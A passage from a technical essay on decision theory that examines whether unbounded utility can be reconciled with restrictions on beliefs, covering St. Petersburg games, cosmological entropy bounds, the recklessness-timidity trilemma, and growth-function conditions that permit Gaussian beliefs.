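where k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Entropy measures how many different states a system could be in, so a limit on entropy is also a limit on information. For an object with the mass and volume of a human brain, the entry *Bekenstein bound* gives a limit of about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The true maximum is probably far lower. Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, derives limits for ordinary large objects that are usually much tighter.

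The size of the region we can affect depends on how the universe expands. We find how far a light signal sent now can ever get by adding up the distances c dt it covers, each divided by the scale factor a(t), which measures how much space has stretched by time t. If a grows exponentially, as it does when a cosmological constant dominates, the total is finite. There is then an event horizon, a distance beyond which nothing we do will ever have an effect.

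Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, calculate the entropy of our present event horizon as (2.6 ± 0.3) × 10¹²² k. Everything inside the horizon has an entropy of only about 10¹⁰³ k. According to *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024), the horizon's entropy can serve as an upper bound on the entropy of the universe if a cosmological constant dominates. That bound allows a finite number of possible states, about 10 to the power 10¹²².

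A limit like this would make the expected value of the St. Petersburg game finite. If each unit of utility takes at least one bit of information to realise, utility can't exceed about 3.8 × 10¹²². The game then has to stop after 407 tosses, and its expected value is about 407 units.

If an agent is certain that only finitely many outcomes are possible, those outcomes include a best and a worst. Any utility function is then bounded on the outcomes the agent thinks possible, so the agent's utility is no longer unbounded in any useful sense. This defence therefore avoids the problem by giving up the unbounded utility that the restriction on beliefs was supposed to save.

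It is also hard to see how anyone could be certain of a particular upper limit. Egan and Lineweaver give their estimate with a margin of error, as any measurement needs. An agent with a Gaussian belief about the true limit is in the same position as the agent with the box of tickets, in that it is certain a limit exists but can't name a number that it is certain the limit doesn't exceed.

The existence of a limit depends on theory as well as measurement. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) points out that the sum for the event horizon may not converge, in which case there is no horizon. This happens, for example, if the scale factor a grows in proportion to t^(2/3), as in a flat universe that contains only matter. Without a horizon, our light cone, the region our actions can reach, grows without bound. A commenter on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*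 argued that this region will always be finite even if the universe never ends, which is true at any given time but does not set an upper limit on its size.

Physicists also have more than one entropy bound, and these can give very different answers. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies several of them to the part of the universe we can observe now, followed as it expands. Bekenstein's bound grows without limit as this volume expands, while Raphael Bousso's levels off near 10¹²³ k. The reference page *Entropy Bounds* describes another difficulty, the "species problem". The more kinds of field a theory has, the more entropy a region can have, apparently without limit. The usual answer is that nature probably has only finitely many kinds of field, which is reasonable but not certain.

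Let q be the probability that some part of this reasoning is wrong and the agent could face an unlimited St. Petersburg game. Expected utility is then (1 − q) × 407 + q × ∞, which is infinite even if q is one in a trillion, so the defence works only if q is exactly zero. No experiment can reduce q to zero, because moving an agent from any doubt to complete certainty would take infinitely strong evidence, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains.

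Physics can still make enormous outcomes so improbable that expected utility is finite, but beliefs that assign them such low probabilities don't need finite or compact support.

### Quantities with a hard limit

Cromwell's rule has an exception for logic. Once someone has calculated the millionth digit of π, we can give the other nine digits probability zero. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* puts the condition generally: an event may have probability zero only if logic shows that it is false. Lindley gives the example of the width of his desk, in feet. He finds 500 much less reasonable than 2 or 3, but −5 is "illogical". The same distinction applies to many familiar limits:

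| Quantity | Proposed limit | What it would take to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in 20 tosses | At most 20 | A contradiction |
| A party's share of the vote | At most 100% | A contradiction |
| Width of a desk | At least 0 | A contradiction |
| Width of a desk | At most 500 feet | A very strange desk |
| Payment under an insurance policy | At most the sum in the contract | A court that sets the contract aside |
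| Age at death | At most 130 years | Better medicine, or an unusually hardy person |

Certainty about the limit is reasonable in the first three rows, and a uniform distribution over a vote share is a reasonable belief. In the last three rows, the limit is a fact about the world, and we could be wrong about it. It may still be sensible to use such a limit when little depends on it. For example, a tailor can assume that no customer is taller than three metres, because the risk is only one badly fitting suit.

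However, the agent's utility depends on complete outcomes, which include whatever follows from the quantity in the table. A party can't win more than 100% of the vote, but that doesn't limit how good or bad its government will be. To satisfy either restriction, the agent has to be certain of a limit on everything it cares about. If it cares only about the vote share, such a limit follows from logic. But then its utility, if continuous, is already bounded, so it doesn't need a restriction on its beliefs.

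## Problems that remain when every lottery is bounded

If an agent accepts one of the two restrictions anyway, every option it considers has a finite expected utility, and Christiano's contradictions can't arise. The agent may still make choices that look terrible, because some of the problems with unbounded utility arise even in lotteries with only two outcomes.

### Long odds and enormous prizes

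Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

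Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any ranking of such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is a finite payoff so large that this small chance of it is better than the original payoff for certain.
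- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a payoff makes up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- **Non-transitivity:** for some A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, suppose that a ranking isn't timid. Then, for some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for any slight drop in probability. Start with a guaranteed payoff, lower its probability slightly, and raise the payoff until the new gamble is better. Repeat this. For any positive number p, the interval from p to 1 is compact, so finitely many ranges of "close" probabilities cover it, and finitely many steps bring the probability down to p. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

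Every gamble in this proof gives either a payoff or nothing, so finite support permits all of them. An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless if and only if its utility is unbounded. If utility equals years of happy life, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ years is worth 1,000 years. The agent therefore prefers this gamble to a guaranteed century, even though taking it means almost certain immediate death.

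If utility is also unbounded below, the agent would accept a million years of suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁹ years of it.

Risk aversion doesn't necessarily help. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent adjusts probabilities with a function r before using them as weights, so a chance p of y is worth r(p) × u(y). If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance has a weight of 10⁻²⁴. The prize then has to be 10²⁴ times as good as the sure thing instead of 10¹² times, but such a prize exists if utility is unbounded.

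Other parts of Beckstead and Thomas's argument need more than a payoff or nothing:

| Part of the argument | Lotteries it uses | Does finite support block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trilemma | A finite payoff or nothing | No |
| Unbounded utility makes an agent reckless | A finite payoff or nothing | No |
| Timidity has strange consequences | A few finite payoffs | No |
| Recklessness conflicts with dominance | Infinitely many finite payoffs | Yes |
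| Any chance of an infinite payoff beats every finite one | An infinite payoff or nothing | No |

The conflict with dominance comes from a general version of the St. Petersburg lottery. A reckless agent can find payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃, … such that a 2⁻ⁿ chance of xₙ is always better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. A lottery that gives each xₙ with probability 2⁻ⁿ is then better than every payoff it can produce. If we stop the list at x₃₀, the lottery is still better than x₂₉, but it can't be better than x₃₀, so the conflict disappears.

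Finite support doesn't prevent the problem in the last row, because a lottery with an infinitely good prize can have just two outcomes. The assumption that utility is always a real number excludes that prize.

### The price of caution

A defender of unbounded utility can reply that the alternative to recklessness is worse. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle that gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. The rescue is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives, but one win in 100 goes wrong and saves only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it goes wrong. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle gives a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody otherwise. A timid agent may have to prefer the original raffle, and so reject at least one of the changes, even though each change saves ten times as many lives in 99 wins out of 100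 and only one fewer in the other.

Timidity can also make decisions depend on distant places that the agent can't affect. Suppose there is a probability p that n people exist in another galaxy, which is otherwise empty. The agent can either create n people here with a tiny probability q, in cases where the other galaxy is empty, or create N people here whenever the other galaxy is inhabited. Even if N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q, for some values a timid agent won't prefer the second option. Counting the distant people, the choice is between n people with probability p + q and n + N people with probability p.

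The simplest way to avoid recklessness while keeping value unbounded is to ignore extreme outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will still give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. The agent will also treat a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives as no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life.

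These examples make recklessness easier to accept, and Beckstead and Thomas add that intuitions about enormous payoffs may be unreliable. But the devil's last ticket is still unattractive, and the examples show that restricting beliefs leaves an agent with a problem to which every solution has a serious drawback.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) suggests a different rule, that an agent may choose any option that isn't stochastically dominated. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Between a sure gain of 1 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000, neither dominates the other when the two are considered alone. But if the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, many gambles with higher expected value become dominant. A gamble that has higher expected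 value only because of a tiny chance of an extreme payoff does not, so the agent may refuse it.

Compact support undermines this proposal. Suppose the value of the rest of the world doesn't depend on the choice, and m is the lowest value in its support. A sure gain of 1 then guarantees a total of at least m + 1. A gamble that might pay nothing leaves some chance of a lower total, so it can't dominate the sure gain, however favourable it is. Tarsney's rule would therefore no longer recommend the ordinary gambles it was meant to recommend to an agent whose beliefs have compact support.

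### Beliefs that are almost the same

Expected utility can also change greatly when beliefs hardly change. The lotteries that Hosoya uses against unbounded utility get ever closer to the status quo, yet each is still better than the same fixed improvement on it. The 40th gives a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance (less than one in a trillion) of a prize with utility above 2⁴⁰, and otherwise the status quo.

A one-in-a-million doubt about an upper limit could dominate expected utility, and a small change to any belief can have the same effect. Mixing a lottery with a tiny chance of a good enough outcome raises its expected utility above any target. If the original lottery has finite support, so does the mixture.

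Nobody knows their own beliefs exactly. If utility always lies between 0 and 100, an agent that misjudges every probability by at most one in a billion will misjudge expected utility by at most one ten-millionth. If utility is unbounded, equally small misjudgments of probability can make expected utility wrong by any amount.

Continuity returns if the agent confines all its beliefs to a single compact set and has a continuous utility function. But this also puts a limit on every utility the agent will ever consider. Allowing each belief its own compact set, as the original compromise does, permits Hosoya's sequence, so the jump remains.

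### Where the game stops

The St. Petersburg game, with prizes of 2ⁿ units of utility, is worth exactly N if it stops after N tosses and pays nothing when no head has appeared. The table shows what happens when the alternative is a sure 30:

| Last toss allowed | Value of the game | Chance of winning more than 30 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.15% | Sure 30 |
| 29 | 29 | 6.25% | Sure 30 |
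| 31 | 31 | 6.25% | The game |
| 407 | 407 | 6.25% | The game |

The games that stop after 29 and 31 tosses pay different amounts only if the first head comes on toss 30 or toss 31, which has a probability of about 1.4 in a billion. In either game, the player has a nearly 94% chance of winning less than the sure 30.

The reversal at 30 isn't alarming by itself, since a mistaken choice between 29 and 30 loses only one unit. The larger problem is that the value keeps rising with the cut-off long after further tosses stop noticeably changing the odds. Raising the cut-off from 30 tosses to 407 multiplies the value by more than thirteen. If the prize for toss n is 4ⁿ instead, the value is 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2, and raising the cut-off from 30 to 40 makes the game about a thousand times as valuable.

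This problem remains when the agent is uncertain about the cut-off. Suppose prizes are again 2ⁿ, and the agent is 90% sure that the game stops after 20 tosses but gives a 10% chance to its lasting for up to 1,000. The game is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118, most of which comes from the less likely hypothesis. An agent whose beliefs have finite support can always calculate such a value, but it depends mainly on the longest version of the game that the agent takes seriously.

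### Triple or nothing

Problems also arise when an agent makes several decisions in a row. The forum post *Triple or nothing paradox* describes a casino where a player with $1 may repeatedly bet everything on a fair coin. Heads triples the player's money, and tails loses all of it. To avoid arguments about the value of money, suppose the casino pays in units of utility.

A bet is always worth 1.5 times what the player already has, so it always looks better than going home. A plan to play n rounds and then stop gives 3ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ and nothing otherwise, which makes it worth 1.5ⁿ:

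| Plan | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 round | 1 in 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Play 2 rounds | 1 in 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Play 10 rounds | 1 in 1,024 | 59,049 | 57.7 |
| Play 100 rounds | About 1 in 10³⁰ | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ | About 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Never stop | 0 | None | 0 |

Each plan that stops has only two possible final payoffs and is worse than the plan with one more round. No plan is best. A player who chooses the better option in every round never stops, and so loses everything with probability 1.

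The plan of never stopping has a value of zero, even though the values of the plans that do stop grow without limit. Some commenters took the limit of those values as the value of never stopping, and so called it infinite. Another commenter said the player's mistake is to value each bet as if it were the last and then keep betting.

Restricting beliefs to a limited number of rounds gives the player a best plan where there was none, but that plan is reckless. If the casino closes after 100 rounds, the player should play all 100 and accept a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰ of leaving with anything.

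John Kelly, who studied repeated bets at Bell Labs in the 1950s, proposed maximising the average logarithm of wealth instead. *The Kelly Criterion* stresses that this avoids the near-certain ruin that comes from repeatedly staking a whole fortune. If the casino allowed smaller bets, a player following Kelly's rule would stake a quarter of their holdings each time, and those holdings would typically grow by about 6% per round. The rule suits people who want their money to grow reliably, but an agent whose utility equals its holdings would reject it, because expected holdings would grow by only 12.5% per round, compared with 50% for betting everything.

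A better defence is that a choice can lack a best plan for reasons that have little to do with probability, as with Eve's apple. One commenter on *Triple or nothing paradox* proposes a box that contains one unit of utility and gains another every hour until someone opens it. There is no best time to open the box. There is also no best choice among outcomes with utilities ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, even though these utilities are bounded.

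Still, the problem is much less serious when utility is bounded. If the upper limit is 1, an agent can choose an outcome worth more than 0.999 and know that no other choice would gain it more than 0.001. In the casino, every plan falls short of some other plan by at least a million units, and the same is true for any larger number, so the agent can't even choose a plan that is nearly best.

### Money pumps and endless bets

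Bounded lotteries do stop the money pumps that rely on options of infinite value, such as Lin's wasted journey. When expected utilities are finite, the Countable Sure Thing Principle holds. So if Lin's ticket will be better than the stranger's whatever she learns, it is already better, and she has no reason to set out.

A finite series of trades that each raise expected utility cannot leave the agent certain to be worse off than at the start. Finite support also blocks McGee's infinite series of bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* notes that this series assumes the agent considers infinitely many states of the world possible. For example, an agent certain that the first tail will come by toss 3 refuses McGee's fourth bet because it thinks it can only lose.

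An infinite series of separate gambles can still go wrong. Pruss (2022) describes independent bets that each have a positive expected gain. In one version, the bets start at n = 2, and bet n yields a gain of n with probability 1/n² and a loss of 1/(2n) otherwise. The expected gain from bet n is slightly more than 1/(2n).

The probabilities of winning add up to a finite number, so the player almost surely wins only finitely often. The losses follow the series ½ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …), which grows without limit even if we leave out the terms for the bets the player wins. The player therefore ends up with an infinite loss, and has a one-in-two chance of never winning. This is consistent with the law of large numbers, which applies to the average gain per bet. That average approaches zero even though the total loss keeps growing.

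In another post from the same month, Pruss (2022) argues that such disasters make it more reasonable to refuse long shots even in a finite series, when the remaining chance of winning is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. He also considers a case where infinitely many people are each offered one bet, and person n has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units. If everyone plays, almost surely only finitely many win.

An expected-utility maximiser can give Yudkowsky's answer to McGee, that any finite number of the bets is worth accepting. This answer is consistent, but it requires the agent to keep accepting bets that are less and less likely to win, because the rare large wins keep the expected total positive.

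### Decisions that shape later decisions

Christiano doubted that an agent could apply finite support to one decision at a time. A person might face infinitely many decisions over a lifetime, each with only finitely many possible outcomes. How that person's parents choose to raise them affects how they will act in all of those decisions. The parents therefore face infinitely many possible outcomes, even if their child never does.

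Suppose the child will meet problem n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and that a patient child gains 2ⁿ from that problem while an impatient one gains nothing. Once the child knows which problem it has met, everything about its choice is finite. But each problem adds 1 to the expected value of teaching patience, so for the parents that value is infinite.

A single person can be in the same position. Suppose a gambler entering the triple-or-nothing casino knows that after each win there is a one-in-three chance of losing the nerve to continue. The chance that the gambler's nerve would last exactly N rounds is ½ × (⅔)ᴺ, and playing N rounds has an expected utility of 1.5ᴺ. Each possible N therefore adds ½ to the expected utility of entering, so the total is infinite even though every plan the gambler might follow has a finite expected utility.

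Finite support requires the gambler to be certain that they will have left by some particular round. If that is round M, entering the casino is worth M/2 + 1, which is 11 if M is 20 and 501 if M is 1,000. The gambler needs to know a hard limit on how long they will keep playing, which they are unlikely to learn from experience.

Christiano thought this difficulty was worse than abstract worries about continuity. He concluded that giving up infinite distributions probably means giving up the spirit of unbounded utility. A defender can reply that finite lotteries are enough to determine the utility of every outcome, so unbounded utility still describes real preferences. But that reply doesn't settle what the parents should believe about the decisions their child will face.

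The parents could limit how quickly the stakes grow relative to the probabilities, without limiting the number of decisions. If problem n arises with probability 3⁻ⁿ, and otherwise none of these problems arises, teaching patience is worth ⅔ + (⅔)² + (⅔)³ + … = 2. Patience then has a finite value even though the list of problems is endless, but finite support rules out this belief too.

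## Gaussian beliefs and limits on how fast utility grows

The parents' problem disappeared once the probabilities shrank faster than the stakes grew. Gaussian beliefs can be safe for the same reason. A Gaussian gives positive probability to arbitrarily large values, but those probabilities fall so quickly that every polynomial or exponential utility function has a finite expectation. This mostly answers the question, raised in the 2022 forum debate, of what pair of conditions on belief and utility would allow Gaussians.

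### Expected utility under a Gaussian

If an agent's belief about a quantity X is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the probability density at x is proportional to e^(−x²/(2s²)). Expected utility is finite if this density shrinks enough faster than utility grows.

A Gaussian density decays faster than any power of x grows, so every polynomial utility function has a finite expectation. If X has mean 0 and standard deviation s, the expectations of X², X⁴ and X⁶ are s², 3s⁴ and 15s⁶. The coefficient for each even power is a product of consecutive odd numbers, such as 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 for X⁸.

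For the utility function exp(ax), we can combine the two exponents by completing the square:

ax − x²/(2s²) = a²s²/2 − (x − as²)²/(2s²).

The last term describes a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, centred on as² instead of 0. Its total probability is still 1, so the expectation of exp(aX) is exp(a²s²/2).

The formula also shows which values of X contribute most to expected utility. If a = 5 and s = 1, the contributions form a bell curve centred on 5, so half of the expected utility comes from values above 5, even though X exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million cases. This is why cutting off a standard Gaussian at five standard deviations halved the expectation of e⁵ˣ.

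For exp(cx²), with c positive, the exponents combine to

cx² − x²/(2s²) = −(1 − 2cs²)x²/(2s²).

If 2cs² is below 1, the product of the utility exp(cx²) and the Gaussian density with mean 0 and standard deviation s is still a bell curve, only wider, and expected utility is (1 − 2cs²)^(−1/2). If 2cs² equals 1, the growth of utility cancels the fall in probability density, so every interval of length 1 contributes the same amount and expected utility is infinite. If 2cs² is above 1, more distant intervals contribute more, so expected utility is again infinite.

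| Utility | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| x¹⁰ | 945 | 968,000 | 56 million |
| eˣ | 1.65 | 7.39 | 90 |
| e⁵ˣ | 268,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10⁴⁸ |
| exp(x²/10) | 1.12 | 2.24 | Infinite |
| exp(x²) | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first four rows, expected utility is finite for every Gaussian, although it can be enormous. If an agent's utility is exp(x²/10), its expected utility is finite only for Gaussians with variance s² below 5. If the agent believes that x is the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities, each with variance 3, then x has variance 6 and the agent's expected utility is infinite.

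A small increase in the standard deviation s can make expected utility infinite. If utility is exp(x²/200), its expectation is about 7 when s is 9.9, about 22 when s is 9.99, and infinite when s is 10. Few people know their own uncertainty precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

Changing the mean changes these expectations but not whether they are finite. If the mean is m, the expectation of exp(aX) is exp(am + a²s²/2), and the expectation of exp(cX²) is still finite exactly when 2cs² is below 1.

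### Growth functions

These results suggest limiting how fast utility may grow instead of where belief must stop. Föllmer and Schied, in *Stochastic Finance*, a textbook on the mathematics of financial risk, do this with a gauge function, or growth function, g. It is a continuous function of the outcome that never falls below 1, and it restricts both utility and belief:

- Utility must be continuous, and for some constant c its absolute value must never exceed c × g.
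- A permitted lottery must give g a finite expectation.

The expected absolute value of utility is then at most c times the expectation of g, so every permitted utility function is integrable under every permitted lottery.

We can't relax either condition while keeping the other. If g has infinite expectation under a lottery, then g is a permitted utility function that isn't integrable under that lottery. Now suppose that no multiple of g bounds |u| for some utility function u. For each n, we can choose an outcome xₙ where |u(xₙ)| > 2ⁿg(xₙ). Give each xₙ probability 2⁻ⁿ/g(xₙ), and give any leftover probability to one fixed outcome. Each xₙ adds only 2⁻ⁿ to the expectation of g, so the lottery is permitted. But each xₙ also adds more than 1 to the expectation of |u|, which is therefore infinite.

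The choice of g determines how much room the agent has on each side:

| Growth function g | Gaussians permitted | Utility functions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Bounded continuous functions |
| max(1, \|x\|) | All | Those that grow no faster than a straight line |
| exp(a\|x\|) | All | Polynomials, and exp(bx) if b is between −a and a |
| exp(\|x\|^(1+t)), with t between 0 and 1 | All | Polynomials and all exponentials exp(bx) |
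| exp(x²/10) | Those with variance below 5 | All of the above, and exp(x²/10) |
| exp(exp(\|x\|)) | None | All of the above, and exp(cx²) for every c |

The second row already covers many agents. It permits every lottery with a finite average distance from zero, including some with heavy tails, whose probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. Suppose outcomes are nonnegative amounts of money, and the agent prefers more money but dislikes risk. Its utility function is concave and therefore lies below some straight line, so a finite average amount of money guarantees a finite expected utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's “Foundations of Statistics,” and Other Models* credits this observation to a 1974 paper by Ryan.

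The last row excludes even very narrow Gaussians. If s is 0.1, the exponent in the Gaussian density is −50x², and the exponent in g is exp(|x|). At x = 5, these are −1,250 and about 148, so the product of the density and g is still tiny. But exp(x) overtakes 50x² at about x = 8.1, which is 81 standard deviations from the mean. Beyond that point the product grows without limit, so the expectation is infinite. An agent who insists on this growth function must give up all Gaussians because of events that no experiment could distinguish from impossible ones.

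The growth function g(x) = exp(|x|^(1+t)) gives a more useful answer to the forum question. When t = ½ and the Gaussian has standard deviation s, the combined exponent is |x|^1.5 − x²/(2s²). This is negative once |x| exceeds 4s⁴, and it then falls fast enough to make the expectation finite. For a standard Gaussian, the expectation of g is about 6.2.

This growth function also permits every exponential utility function. Once |x| exceeds b², b|x| is smaller than |x|^1.5, so exp(b|x|) can exceed g only on a finite interval, and a large enough constant multiple of g bounds it there too. For example, e²ˣ is never more than about 3.3 times g. The agent can therefore combine any Gaussian belief with any polynomial or exponential utility function, without having to be certain that x has an upper limit.

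Among the growth functions that permit every Gaussian, none grows fastest. If g has a finite expectation under every Gaussian, so does (1 + x²) × g, because the extra factor grows too slowly to make the expectation infinite. Wanting to keep Gaussian beliefs therefore doesn't determine which g to use.

The method also works when the logarithm of a quantity is Gaussian, as in many economic models of wealth. The standard family of utility functions that Hosoya mentions, (w^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ) for wealth w, is exponential in the logarithm of w, so its expectation is finite for every θ and every such belief. For example, if θ is 3, median wealth is 100,000 euros and the logarithm of wealth has a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent is indifferent between this lottery and about 78,000 euros for certain.

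### Continuity with unbounded utility

So far we have taken the utility function as given and used g to restrict it. Economists also want to know which preferences lead to such a function. Ordinary continuity forces utility to be bounded, because lotteries can approach a sure 0 without losing value. For example, a lottery that pays 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ and 0 otherwise approaches a sure 0 as n grows, but its expected utility is always 1 if utility equals x.

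Dillenberger and Krishna use a stricter notion of convergence in a 2014 article that Hosoya discusses. Lotteries converge to P in this sense if, for every continuous function that grows no faster than g, the function's expectation under the lotteries approaches its expectation under P. According to *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012), this is equivalent to ordinary weak convergence plus convergence of the expectation of g.

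*Two-Regime Risk Measures under Convex Loss* (2026) explains that if g grows like |x|, we can measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance. The distance between two lotteries is the smallest average distance we have to move probability along the line to turn one into the other. The nth lottery in the sequence has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an outcome 2ⁿ away from 0, so its distance from a sure 0 is always 1. The sequence therefore no longer approaches a sure 0, and an agent with continuous preferences can still value every lottery in it at 1.

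The representation theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries that give g a finite expectation. Such a ranking satisfies independence and is continuous in the new sense if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of a continuous utility function that grows no faster than g.

The proof turns the unbounded case into the bounded one by dividing utility by g:

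1. Multiply the probability of each outcome by g at that outcome. The resulting weights needn't add up to 1, but their total is the expectation of g, which is finite.
2. Divide any function that grows no faster than g by g. The result is bounded. Its total under the weights equals the original function's expectation under the lottery, because the factor of g cancels. For example, if g = max(1, |x|), a prize of 1,000 with probability 0.002 gets weight 2 and adjusted utility 1, and contributes 2 either way.
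3. Lotteries therefore converge in the new sense exactly when their weights converge in the ordinary sense.
4. Grandmont's argument for bounded utility now applies to the weights. It gives a bounded continuous function v such that the agent ranks lotteries by the weighted total of v. The utility function is v × g.

Conversely, if utility is continuous and grows no faster than g, convergence in the new sense preserves expected utilities by definition, and therefore preferences.

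Even with the new notion of convergence, expected utility can still be sensitive to small errors in probability. To prevent this, all the agent's beliefs must satisfy the same upper bound on the expectation of some function that grows faster than g. Suppose utility is x and the agent considers only lotteries for which the expectation of X² is at most 100. If it misjudges every probability by at most ε, it misjudges expected utility by at most 2 × √(100ε). When ε is one in a billion, the error in expected utility is less than 0.001.

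All Gaussians with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 10 satisfy this condition. But the agent needs a reason to be certain that the standard deviation is at most 10. This demands less than certainty about X itself, because each of these Gaussians still gives positive probability to every interval.

### Conditions on preference

When outcomes are numbers and more is better, expected utility doesn't require a continuity condition on nearby lotteries. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, consider rankings of all the lotteries that give g a finite expectation. They require independence, a condition much like mixture continuity, and that a lottery be at least as good as any lottery it stochastically dominates. The ranking then has an expected utility function that never decreases but may have jumps,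 and its absolute value never exceeds a constant multiple of g.

The limit on growth follows from the preference for more. If utility outgrew every multiple of g in the upward direction, the agent could face a permitted lottery with prizes like the xₙ above. The full lottery dominates every version that keeps the first N prizes and replaces the rest with a fixed lower amount. The values of these versions rise without limit, so the full lottery couldn't have a finite value. But the other conditions imply that every permitted lottery has a finite value.

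The theorem depends on which lotteries the agent considers. Delbaen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who values a lottery only by how fast its upper tail shrinks. The agent considers lotteries over positive numbers for which t² × P(X ≥ t) approaches a finite limit as t grows, and uses that limit as the lottery's value. The value is 1 if the chance of getting at least t is 1/t² for every t above 1, and 4 if that chance is 4/t² for every t above 2. Every lottery with compact support has value 0.

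This agent satisfies independence and never prefers a dominated lottery. But no utility function represents its preferences, because every sure outcome would need the same utility, which would make all lotteries equally good. No growth function defines the agent's set of lotteries, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Fishburn's conditions do exclude this agent. It is indifferent between all sure outcomes but prefers the lottery with value 1 to any of them. This breaks his rule that a lottery is no better than y if it is certain to give something no better than y. Fishburn's axioms are both necessary and sufficient for finite expected utility, and they do not require a growth function or a notion of closeness between outcomes.

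Spinu and Wakker show that Delbaen and colleagues' expected utility results follow from Fishburn's theorem. They suppose that one of Fishburn's conditions fails, then construct a St. Petersburg lottery within the set of lotteries with a finite expectation of g. This lottery would have infinite value, which contradicts the assumption that every lottery in the set has finite value.

Wakker's 1993 theorem drops more of the assumptions about which lotteries are available. Its main condition is truncation-continuity. Truncating a lottery from above at y means replacing every outcome better than y with y. If a lottery is better than some simple lottery, then for some y the truncated lottery must also be better than that simple lottery. Likewise, if a lottery is worse than some simple lottery, it must still be worse when we raise every outcome below some y to y.

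A Gaussian passes this test if utility is x. A standard Gaussian has expected utility 0, which is better than a sure loss of 0.01. Truncating it at 2 lowers its expected utility to about −0.0085, which is still better than the sure loss. A closer comparison may need a higher truncation point y, but a suitable y always exists because the part of expected utility that comes from outcomes above y shrinks to zero as y grows.

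Wakker's theorem also has two other conditions that help to exclude St. Petersburg lotteries:

- Under a form of dominance called conditional monotonicity, the agent can't value the ordinary St. Petersburg game at 7, because shortened versions that never pay more are worth more than 7.
- Every lottery must be exactly as good as some simple lottery, so the agent can't rank the game above all of them either.

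Truncation-continuity is needed for lotteries with unlimited gains and unlimited losses. By symmetry, an agent might value an even chance of winning or losing the payoff of a St. Petersburg game at 0. This would meet the requirement that some simple lottery be equally good, and it would make the gamble better than a sure loss of 1. But truncating the gamble from above at any y limits the gains and not the losses, which makes it worse than a sure loss of 1, so the agent can't keep the gamble in the set.

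Fishburn truncates more drastically, by conditioning on the result being no better than y. For the standard Gaussian, this gives about −0.055 instead of −0.0085 at y = 2, and about −0.0044 at y = 3, so the Gaussian passes Fishburn's test too, with a slightly higher cut-off. Wakker shows that the difference matters when probabilities are only finitely additive, so that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events needn't add up to the probability of their union. In that case, Fishburn's simpler condition can fail even though expected utility is finite.

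Wakker applies the same method to Savage's theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Savage's axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage hadn't foreseen. Wakker blames the requirement that the agent rank every possible act, including acts with infinite or undefined expected utility. Relaxing only that requirement makes Savage's other axioms compatible with unbounded utility and Gaussian beliefs. This supports the general strategy of restricting lotteries, although the conditions still don't determine which integrable lotteries the evidence supports.

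### Does the growth function depend on utility?

Hosoya objects that a growth function can't give us an independent account of continuity. For any continuous utility function u, we can set g = max(1, |u|), and preferences based on u then count as continuous on the lotteries that g permits. So the condition can exclude agents with continuous utility functions only if we choose g first. If we instead choose g to suit the utility function, which lotteries count as close also depends on what the agent wants, which Hosoya finds "a little odd".

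In one sequence of lotteries, the nth gives a prize of 2^(n/2) with probability 2⁻ⁿ and 0 otherwise. The expected prize shrinks to zero, so with g = max(1, |x|) the lotteries approach a sure 0. But the expected square of the prize is always 1, so with g = max(1, x²) they don't. An agent with utility x and one with utility x² may therefore disagree about whether the lotteries approach a sure 0, even if they agree about every probability.

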